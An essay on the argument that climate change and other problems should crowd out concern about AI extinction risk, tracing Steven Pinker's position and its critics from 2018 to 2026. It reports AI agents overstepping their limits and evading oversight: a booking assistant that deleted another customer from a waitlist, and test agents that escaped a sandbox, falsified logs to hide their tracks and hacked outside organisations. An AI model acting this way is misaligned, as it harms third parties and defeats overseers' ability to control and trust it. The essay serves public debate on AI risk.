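# The argument that climate change and other problems should crowd out concern about AI risk

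## AI risk, climate change and the dispute over priorities

The crowding-out argument is that another problem, most often climate change, needs the world's limited attention and money, so people should not take seriously the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The psychologist Steven Pinker is its best-known advocate, but people who otherwise have little in common with him also make it.

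A speaker's focal problem is the one they treat as most important and measure other problems against. Climate change is the focal problem for the climate writer Bill McKibben in *A human environmentalism*, where he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" his world has faced. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as the risk from an asteroid big enough to kill everyone.

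In economics, opportunity cost is what the same money, time or attention would have achieved in its best other use. If a foundation pays for AI safety research when its next choice was malaria nets, the opportunity cost is the lives the nets would have saved. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or effort, which can differ greatly from the size of the whole problem. For example, the first smoke alarm in a house adds more safety than the tenth, although the danger of fire is the same.

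### What people who warn of AI risk claim

AI risk, in the narrow sense, is the risk that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. The leading American AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in every area. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. The result could be a system that plans and hacks better than any person while working towards something nobody asked for. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. "We haven't yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity," Nate Soares said in an interview for DT Next's *Loss of control*. Soares runs a non-profit that works on the problem and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

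The claim does not require a machine that hates people or is conscious. The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) describes a small example. A user in Australia asked an AI assistant to book a place in a popular gym class. The assistant reportedly found a flaw in the booking software and deleted another customer from the waiting list so that its user would move up. The user had not told it to do this. The assistant pursued its goal in a way that a decent person would have ruled out without thinking.

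A much larger case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set thousands of AI agents a nearly impossible cybersecurity task in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to the same newspaper, the agents began communicating on an unauthorised message board and manipulated logs to cover their tracks. They eventually broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to look for clues to beating the test. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, then reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

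Nobody died, and the step from these events to human extinction is an extrapolation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made that extrapolation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a swarm of agents with the same faulty aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He added that those abilities may come soon because AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand the results.

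Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, describe a worry that companies will give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons, and that later systems will resist attempts to shut them down. An AI might also ruin humanity slowly, by hoarding the resources that people need for food and medicine. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that "we are very far away" from any of this and that he would worry about an escaped virus first. The people who give these warnings mostly agree that today's systems could not do this, and are warning about systems that companies are still trying to build.

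Misuse differs from loss of control because the AI does what its user wants, as when it helps a terrorist make a virus. According to Broad and Metz, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could have led towards biological weapons. Making AI perfectly obedient to its users would not prevent misuse, and Amodei accordingly lists it separately from loss of control and economic disruption.

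AI already does harm. A hiring program may mark down applicants of one sex or race, and an illustrator may lose work to an image generator. In the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball adds large amounts of machine-made junk text, the taking of intellectual property and the energy data centres use. Ball points out that none of this depends on AI becoming powerful enough to displace humanity. He regards these harms as serious and the extinction story as a myth that suits the industry. "AI is dangerous" can therefore mean several things, and a person may firmly believe one of them while dismissing another.

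### Why climate change is the usual comparison

Broad and Metz list asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and solar eruptions among the other things that might wipe out humanity, but climate change is the one that is repeatedly discussed alongside AI. One reason is that people cause both, as the summary to The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) notes. The better reason is that the two problems look so different when compared.

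The journalist Chico Harlan contrasts climate change with AI risk in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* (roughly, "Has AI overtaken climate change in threatening humanity with extinction?"). Scientists have established that burning fossil fuels heats the planet. Remedies such as solar power and electric vehicles work and are plentiful. Governments meet every year to negotiate over the problem, and though the summits are tedious, the outlook has improved. Earlier projections pointed to as much as 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, while current policies point to about 2.6°C, which is still far more than countries have said they can tolerate.

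Harlan found hardly any of this with AI. Even the boldest forecasts of extinction seldom include an account of how it would happen, and nobody has a proven remedy. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to him one slow scenario in which people automate more and more until a whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong.

Climate change is also causing visible harm. In July 2026, floods in Assam, in north-eastern India, killed more than a hundred people and displaced some 700,000, according to India Today NE's *The Machine That Heats the World It Promises to Save*. Deforestation and riverbed quarrying made the disaster worse, so climate change was not the only cause, but the warming trend is not in doubt. The World Meteorological Organization estimates a 91 per cent chance that at least one year between 2026 and 2030 will be more than 1.5°C warmer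 than the late nineteenth century. Governments built the 2015 Paris Agreement around that threshold.

Climate change also has established institutions and budgets, whatever one thinks of their results. The COP30 summit in Brazil produced no plan for leaving fossil fuels, although 82 countries pressed for one. The summit also heard a call to triple existing funding for adapting to a hotter world. For anyone deciding where the next dollar should go, a known problem with known remedies and institutions to fund has obvious appeal compared with a danger that even those who warn of it struggle to describe.

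### A certain harm and a possible extinction

People often rank AI risk and climate change on one scale, though "worse" can mean different things. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told Harlan that AI poses the greater risk of ending humanity. Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in the same weeks that climate change, unlike AI, is not a hypothetical threat, because it is killing people now. She pointed to the summer's heatwaves in Europe and a deadly ice collapse in Nepal.

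Ord and Stokes could both be right, because Ord is comparing the chances of the very worst outcome while Stokes is comparing deaths that have already happened. One danger can rank above another on the first measure and below it on the second. Similarly, a driver may be far more likely to scrape the car this year than to die in it, but still have good reason to wear a seat belt.

Climate change and AI each involve both certain and possible harms. Climate feedbacks might push warming much further than expected. *The Precipice*, expanding.mind's online outline of Ord's book, describes the chance that climate change directly causes extinction this century as very small but not yet excluded. AI certainly does some harm already, as Ball's list shows. A fair comparison would weigh the two problems on their present harms and, separately, on their worst cases.

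Ranking all these problems on a single list requires a further rule, such as multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Nobody agrees on how likely extinction by AI is, and it would be so bad that it tends to outweigh everything else. A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, complained in September 2026 that extinction overshadows other harms in this way. If a rogue AI seized the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone else out, that would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but it looks trivial compared with the end of the species. The writer allowed that extinction may be "a very real risk" but still thought focusing on it was a poor way to think about AI.

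Feelings are not much of a guide to priorities either. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why flying frightens people more than driving does. This tendency might inflate fear of AI, but it might equally have made people too comfortable with a warming planet.

### Why the dispute revived in autumn 2026

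The Hugging Face affair had already unsettled people inside the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that at the end of July, employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary.

Public alarm came in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how he accused both companies on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the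 decade. Sceptics had long suspected that such warnings were advertising for the product. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares.

Some of his colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at greater than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His estimate was widely repeated, often without its qualifications. It was his own and not the company's, and he also said that the risk from current models is low (Financial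 Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

Amodei published his essay that Saturday. He called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable so that safety work could keep up, and said explicitly that he was not calling for a halt. Under his plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider deal that included authoritarian states. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk, of xAI, endorsed the call, and that some critics suspected new rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported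 it.

Little in Coxon's message was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, since many Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen just as easily with a true warning as with a false one, so the number of views is not evidence about the risk, whereas outsiders can at least investigate the summer's break-ins.

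People focused on climate change replied within days. In *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter from the Indian newspaper Mint, Bhattacharya and Bera told readers to fear climate change more than an AI apocalypse, though they granted that the odds being quoted for one, however unscientific, deserved to be taken seriously. Stokes complained that AI was taking up all our attention. Harlan found climate activists worried that world leaders, then gathering at the United Nations, would neglect warming. He expected President Trump and President Xi Jinping to discuss AI safety when they met in Washington that week, and thought climate change unlikely to come up. But Trump calls climate change a hoax, so its absence from the talks would not show that AI had crowded it out.

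The dispute was still going in November, when Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, called the claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. They see a bigger threat in the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They treat AI as part of the climate problem and reject only the story about extinction.

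In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes two apocalyptic outlooks among scientifically literate people, one about global warming and one about AI, and says they are held by "two almost completely distinct groups". In many societies the first is now seen as a left-of-centre cause and the second as a right-libertarian one. Schliesser finds the lack of contact between the groups peculiar but does not try to explain it. He does think it is harmful, because people who fear self-improving AI show little curiosity about why the climate movement has failed politically, although they too will need governments to agree on who bears the costs and how much risk to accept.

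Schliesser offers this as an impression, without survey evidence, and there are exceptions. McKibben has spent his career on climate change, and he also counts the warnings of extinction among the "pretty good reasons to pull the plug" on AI. If the general pattern holds, though, many people who argue about priorities have studied one of the two problems closely and know the other mainly as competition for media attention.

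If climate change is as certain and as grave as Stokes and McKibben say, is that a good reason to set AI risk aside?

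## Pinker's argument, from 2018 to 2026

The best-known version of the argument comes from "Existential Threats", a chapter in Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The book argues that reason and science have made human life better and can keep doing so, so Pinker has to address the possibility that a catastrophe will end that progress. His essay in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, adapted from the chapter, is a clear, short statement of his view.

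### The finite budget

Pinker begins the essay by complaining that the list of ways the world might end has "ballooned". People had long worried about overpopulation and nuclear war. Now they also had to worry about swarms of nanobots, an AI that turns us into raw materials, and teenagers who might brew a genocidal virus or take down the internet from their bedrooms. Rich technologists were funding research institutes to look for more threats.

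He then asks what harm there could be in thinking about such things, since the worst result, if extinction is at stake, would seem to be a few unnecessary precautions. Pinker replies that false alarms can set off real disasters, such as the invasion of Iraq, and that people who think humanity is doomed may stop trying, which he considers the greatest danger. Between these two points, he makes the crowding-out argument in a single paragraph. Humanity, he writes, has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He calls the threats of climate change and nuclear war "unmistakable" and says they will take immense effort to deal with. Listing them with exotic scenarios of "minuscule or unknown probabilities", he argues, can "only dilute the sense of urgency".

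Pinker does not mention AI in that paragraph, but it becomes an argument about AI through the way he sorts the threats later in the essay. He compares annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, the programming fault that many people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. He considers overpopulation and resource shortages less fanciful, but thinks that better farming, smaller families and markets are already dealing with them. That leaves climate change and nuclear war, which he calls real and "nowhere near being solved".

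Pinker thinks people can solve both climate change and the threat of nuclear war. He lists carbon pricing, zero-carbon energy and carbon capture for the climate, and measures such as taking missiles off alert and verified cuts for nuclear weapons. He writes that the world has already reduced its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent and its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP by 44 per cent. The carbon figure makes progress look better than it is, because total emissions can rise while emissions per dollar fall, as long as the economy grows faster than emissions. But his argument requires only that effort spent on these problems does some good, and the figures support that.

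### The argument in five steps

Pinker wrote the argument as a few sentences of prose. Applied to AI and broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. People have limited money, brainpower and capacity for worry.
2. Climate change and nuclear war are real and unsolved.
3. The probability of an AI catastrophe is minuscule or unknown.
4. When AI catastrophe is on the same list as climate change and nuclear war, people treat them alike.
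5. So people who draw up lists of serious threats should leave AI catastrophe off.

Pinker never states step 5 explicitly. He urges people to "prioritize the threats", which could mean putting AI at the bottom of the list. But he also says that listing exotic scenarios alongside real dangers can only do harm, which seems to imply that people should leave them off.

In step 1, Pinker treats the separate budgets of money, brainpower and anxiety as one. Money is the simplest case, since a government cannot spend the same million pounds on AI safety and on wind turbines. Brainpower is similar, at least in the short run, because a physicist who goes to work on AI alignment has stopped working on fusion. It is much less obvious that worrying more about one problem means worrying less about another. A parent who becomes worried about a child's health does not automatically become calmer about the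 mortgage. Pinker gives no separate evidence for including anxiety in the budget.

For step 4, Pinker draws on his own field, cognitive psychology, which he says has shown that people are poor at judging probabilities, especially small ones. Instead, they play scenarios out in their minds, and if they can imagine two equally well, they may consider them equally probable. Someone who has seen one good film about nuclear war and another about murderous robots might think the two were about equally likely, and would then worry no more about the real danger than about the invented one. This is a form of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

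He adds that the more ways people can imagine something going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will. This fits less well with the idea of a finite budget, under which a longer list of scenarios would only divide the same alarm into smaller shares. If each new scenario makes people more convinced that something terrible is coming, a longer list may increase their total alarm. Both ideas could be true, since believing a disaster is likely is not the same as being anxious about it, but Pinker doesn't explain how they fit together.

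The argument needs both step 1 and step 4. If readers of a list come to worry about AI as much as they worry about climate change, that alone does the climate no harm, because they may have become more worried about AI without becoming less worried about climate change. More worry about AI has to mean less worry about climate change only if the total amount of worry is fixed.

A shorter list may also not be the remedy. If people give every entry equal weight, whoever writes the list could rank the entries or put rough odds beside them. Pinker would presumably answer that people ignore the odds and respond to the pictures in their heads. If so, leaving AI off an expert's list would also achieve little, because people would still get those pictures from films, and by Pinker's own count Hollywood has made more than 250 about the end of the world.

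The argument depends mostly on step 3, as one early critic noticed. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) agreed that resources are limited but thought the point assumed what Pinker needs to prove. People should spend resources on AI if and only if it is a serious risk, and the two sides disagree about whether it is. Someone who thought that AI was the unmistakable danger and climate change the exaggerated one could use steps 1 and 4 unchanged to conclude that climate change should come off the list.

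Freitas-Groff accepted that the risk might be small, but thought that a reasonable person who knew the case for concern would want at least modest resources spent on it. The five steps don't allow for this position, because they only determine whether a threat belongs on the list.

The phrase "minuscule or unknown" in step 3 also covers two very different situations. It makes sense to ignore a minuscule probability, but an unknown one might be large, so it would be sensible to devote some brainpower to finding out. In the essay, Pinker argues that AI risk scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate and assume that very clever engineers would make very stupid mistakes. Those are reasons to think the probability is low, so his argument relies on "minuscule" rather than "unknown".

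### The reply to Phil Torres

Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres), who wrote about existential risk, was one of the chapter's most persistent critics. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres quotes and answers the book passage by passage. Torres objects, for example, to Pinker's remark that few writers on technological risk think much about the psychological effects of the "drumbeat of doom". The passages on despair that Torres quotes match the newspaper essay almost word for word, so the essay seems to be a fair guide to the chapter.

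In January 2019 Torres attacked the book again, this time in the magazine Salon. The biologist Jerry Coyne asked Pinker what he thought of the article and posted Pinker's emailed reply on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Much of the email is about whether Pinker had quoted people fairly and why he finds the AI scenarios silly. Towards the end, he says the threats he does worry about are climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism.

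His list of real threats had now grown from two to four, and the additions are not existential risks in the strict sense, since nobody expects slow economic growth to kill everyone. Pinker does not seem concerned that four threats might dilute people's urgency more than two. He evidently has no objection to adding a threat if he thinks it is real, so the argument again depends on step 3.

He had also become firmer about step 3. In the 2018 essay he described the probabilities as minuscule or unknown, but in the email he called the AI threat "completely hypothetical". Torres had described his position as "denialism", which Pinker thought was an attempt to borrow the force of "climate denialism". He answered that climate change is real and that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept it, whereas most AI researchers dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

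Pinker was right that climate science rests on measurements and a consensus that AI risk did not have, and still does not. But whether a danger is "hypothetical" is a poor test of whether to take it seriously. A full-scale nuclear war has never happened either, and he is right to worry about one because the weapons exist and governments have plans for using them. Pinker's claim therefore has to be that there are no good grounds for fearing AI.

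Pinker's appeal to AI researchers also depends on what they think at the time. Prospect reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". Hinton's opinion does not show what most researchers think, but some of the field's most eminent scientists now take the risk seriously, so Pinker can no longer settle the matter by pointing to the experts.

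### Language models and malaria

After 2019 Pinker argued less about priorities and more about what AI could do. In the summer of 2022 he took part in a long email discussion about whether language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn by predicting text, would keep improving as companies made them bigger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Aaronson was more impressed by the abilities, as was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who became Pinker's main opponent in 2026.

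Pinker returned to the question of priorities in March 2023, in a statement that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published under the title *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He complained about parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He said they had gone from preventing malaria in poor countries to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers" that would host trillions of uploaded minds.

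Pinker offers this as an example of a bad habit of reasoning, in which people start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. Although one could read the example as a point about opportunity cost, he does not claim there that malaria programmes had lost money. His complaint is about how people concerned with AI arrive at their beliefs, and it would apply even if money were unlimited.

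### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 that includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September 2026, while the argument over Coxon's resignation continued, he wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". He challenged Pinker to defend his position in a public debate at any time and place.

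Pinker refused the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He compared it to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and does not establish what is true. He called Alexander's brilliance enviable and said they agreed on almost everything, including the original aims of effective altruism. But he stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses our bodies as raw material.

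Alexander soon replied on his blog. He conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He wrote that he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's own words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after every sentence. He then went through four arguments against superintelligence from the letter. The first is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. Alexander answered that each generation of language model has plainly been more capable than the one before, and that nobody has given a good reason why this should stop just short of human ability.

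Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November 2026 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay in Quillette named after Tom Lehrer's song about nuclear war. Under the heading "Really? Really?", he opens with the scene from *AI 2027* in which machines cure most diseases and end poverty, then release a dozen biological weapons because people are in their way. He notes that the scenario is more than a thought experiment to Alexander, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

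Four days later Pinker was a guest on the podcast of Michael Shermer, long a prominent figure in the American sceptics' movement. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces the episode by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from. These questions are all about whether the danger is real, not whether the world has better things to worry about.

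By then Pinker and Alexander were closer on policy than their tone suggested. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, says that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. This slightly overstates their agreement, because Robbins also reports that Alexander wants limits on computing power and sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the only alternative if alignment research fails. Robbins says Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause.

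### What Pinker changed his mind about

In the September letter, Pinker acknowledged underestimating how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), which relayed a report by the AI news site The Decoder. By this account, he also had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly, and he now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

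The admission about language models was overdue. In his reply, Alexander cites doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 discussion, the critics' examples included a model that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add one. By 2023 the complaint was that models could not tell that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and Pinker wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and by the time Alexander was writing, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

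Pinker can be wrong about this and still reject AI risk, because he can grant that machines will become very capable but deny that they will want to dominate anyone. According to IT Home, he made that point again in the letter. But the belief that the technology will soon stall is an extra reason to ignore its dangers, and Pinker no longer has that reason.

The admission about recklessness may matter more for the argument. In 2018 Pinker mocked the idea that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be so idiotic as to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". In the 2019 email he pointed out that even his food processor had a safety guard. He was relying on engineers and companies to be careful, as they usually are with kitchen appliances. If the companies have turned out to be more reckless than he expected, he has less reason to assume that they will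 build in safeguards. Releasing a chatbot too early is still much less reckless than handing over control of the world, and Pinker could reasonably say that it calls only for ordinary regulation.

IT Home also notes the irony that many of the people driving the race to release products come from the group that has been warning about the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious examples. This helps explain Pinker's distrust of the warnings, although a company can behave badly and still be right about a danger.

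The change on bioterrorism and cyberattacks is harder to measure. The 2018 essay puts the home-brewed virus and the attack on the internet on the same list as the nanobots, and Pinker later refers to "supposed existential threats such as bioterror and cyberattacks". He doubted that such an attack could bring down civilisation, but he never said that nobody could make a dangerous virus or break into a network. Someone with that doubt can still think it well worth stopping a terrorist from killing ten thousand people, so Pinker may not have changed his view on whether these dangers could end humanity. He does use them differently, as examples of inflated menaces in 2018 and as problems he wants people to work on in 2026.

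Even this smaller change is a problem for step 5. Anyone who had followed the essay in 2018 and dropped the threats it treated as inflated would have dropped engineered viruses and attacks on the internet. Pinker deserves credit for revising his view, but he would have had less evidence for doing so if nobody had been studying these dangers in the meantime. This is a practical reason for the modest spending that Freitas-Groff asked for. It also applies to dangers that turn out to be exaggerated, because nobody can tell in advance which ones those are.

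Agents without constraints come closest to AI risk itself among the dangers Pinker now takes seriously. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face fit the description well. Soares, Amodei and others see such an incident as an early and minor case of what they fear. Pinker can disagree about where it leads, but he can no longer cleanly separate real dangers from AI, because some of the dangers on his list now come from AI.

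The remaining disagreement can be narrow, as it is over biological weapons. In the *AI 2027* scene that Pinker holds up as far-fetched, an AI kills people with engineered diseases, yet bioterrorism is one of the dangers he wants people to work on. He and Alexander both think such weapons could do terrible harm, but they disagree about whether an AI would ever decide to use them for its own purposes.

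### What became of the finite budget

In 2026 Pinker seems to have moved from the finite-budget argument to the complaint that doomerism is unhelpful. Quillette ran his September letter under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." According to IT Home, Pinker wrote that dwelling on doomsday scenarios does not help with the dangers he takes seriously, whereas careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control do. According to its subtitle, the November essay explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

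Neither IT Home's report nor Robbins's scorecard mentions climate change, nuclear war, or a limited supply of money or worry. Alexander's heading describes the letter's four arguments as arguments against superintelligence. The finite-budget argument was not the subject of Pinker and Alexander's debate that autumn, but short accounts like these could easily leave out a passing remark, so they don't show that Pinker has abandoned it.

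In both the 2018 essay and the 2026 letter, Pinker contrasts real problems with one he considers imaginary, and says that talking about the imaginary one does not help. In 2018 the real problems were climate change and nuclear war, and the distraction was AI. In 2026 the real problems include the misuse of AI and badly controlled agents, and the distraction is one particular story about where AI leads. A reader persuaded by the 2018 essay would stop worrying about AI catastrophe and go back to worrying about the climate, while one persuaded by the 2026 letter would put more effort into making AI safe.

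The later version is easier to defend in one respect, because it doesn't require a theory of how worry works. Doom talk could be useless to safety engineers even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited. It could also be "counterproductive" for the reasons Pinker gave in 2018, by diluting people's urgency or making them despair. In that case, the later version would still rely partly on the old argument.

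Talk of doom may contribute to safety engineering. The safeguards in Pinker's letter overlap with what alarmed people in the industry were asking for that same month. In the same essay where he warned about swarms of agents, Amodei offered to admit outside evaluators, a form of the independent oversight Pinker wants. Fear of a catastrophe was at least part of his stated reason, though this does not prove that the fear was justified or that Anthropic will do what he promised.

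Pinker stopped pressing his older argument, but Stokes made much the same one in September when she complained about the attention going to AI. She and Pinker have little in common politically, and each can make the argument without relying on the other's reasons.

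## The same argument made with other problems

Pinker focused on climate change and nuclear war, and Stokes on climate change, but the same argument can be made with other problems. Writers have since made it with war, biological weapons, solar storms, hacking and the harm AI already does. Some people who fear AI have also reversed the argument and used it against work on the climate.

### War, germs and solar storms

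Shortly after Coxon resigned, the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu argued in his online magazine, The Hinternet, that if any threat makes doomerism rational, it is war. He imagines visiting aliens telling us that "Nothing else matters but disarmament." He expects climate change and AI to cause worse problems than they have so far. But he notes that great powers fight one another periodically, that the last big war ended more than eighty years ago, and that some nuclear-armed states are trying to bring down one another's governments. He compares the post-war order to a hostage crisis and sees no reason to think that the people in charge can keep it stable forever.

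That line is about as extreme as the crowding-out argument gets, though Smith-Ruiu attributes it to aliens and makes a milder claim elsewhere. He writes that all the doom scenarios are connected, because a changing climate makes politics less stable and nobody wants a rogue AI in charge of autonomous weapons. If he is right, some work on AI is also work on preventing war.

Smith-Ruiu also suspects that doomerism is a general condition of our time that attaches to one problem after another. He recalls that when 2023 arrived, opponents of the climate activist Greta Thunberg brought up an old message she had shared, which they read as setting a deadline of that year, and pointed out that everyone was still here. One could say the same about nuclear war, which people have feared since 1945. He rightly does not treat eight decades of survival as proof of safety, and by the same reasoning, the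 failure of earlier predictions is weak evidence against warnings about AI.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives much more weight to failed predictions. It treats nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation, global warming and AI as a single series of predictions that technology is about to destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation is still standing. It does concede that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. That concession matters because nobody would be left to count a prediction of human extinction that came true, so anyone who counts past predictions of extinction will always find that they all failed.

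In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, named biological warfare and "possibly nuclear war" as real existential risks. He called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people get from films. He would not rule it out, but compared it to the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan takes AI's abilities seriously, and has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. He also thinks AI products can do a lot of damage that their makers didn't foresee, as when a toy chokes a child.

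Kaplan thinks the Hugging Face break-in was a badly designed test. OpenAI had switched off its model's safety controls, and the thousand agents were one program working on many tasks in parallel. He blames the company for incompetence and negligence. He may be right, but that isn't very reassuring, because a careless test is one way a more capable system might escape. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence and nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

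A review in The Spectator (2025) went further and called solar storms, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter, biological warfare and "even asteroid strike" far likelier than AI to destroy the planet. Astronomers have found most of the very large asteroids that pass near Earth, and they know of none on course to hit us this century, so the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be tiny to be lower than the chance of an asteroid strike.

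### The harm AI does already

Many people who make the argument now cite a problem much closer to AI risk, the harm AI does today. Their argument is stronger than Pinker's in one respect, because present and future dangers of AI compete for the same regulators, committee hearings and computer scientists, whereas climate scientists and AI safety researchers seldom apply for the same jobs. If a parliament passes only one AI law in five years, that law could easily address the wrong danger.

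The economist Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize, made an early version of this argument in The Washington Post in 2021. MIT News summarises his article as a call for oversight of a technology that was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate. Acemoglu told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He ended by asking them to recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

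Alexander quoted both lines in his Astral Codex Ten reply, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* His main objection was that the dangers of AI now do not show that it will be safe later. He imagined someone arguing that, because climate change is already making hurricanes and wildfires worse, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. He also thought that concerns about present and future AI complemented each other. Research into how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions, for example, might later help people tell whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals.

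Alexander then admitted to a little hypocrisy, because he found much of the worry about existing AI unconvincing himself. Acemoglu had put most weight on jobs, but the paper he cited, which he had co-written, found no detectable effect across whole occupations or industries, although workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs.

Alexander was less fair in saying that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu had written that nearly all progress in AI was on narrow tasks and that nothing it could do came close to true reasoning. If that were true and stayed true, superintelligence would be a long way off. The argument was short, and it has aged badly. By August 2026 Acemoglu was saying that people who still think AI is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings plausible words together without understanding, have their heads in the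 sand. In the same interview, Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he praised the mathematical proofs AI was producing. His main worries were still jobs and democracy, and he doubts democracy could survive if more than half of people had no work.

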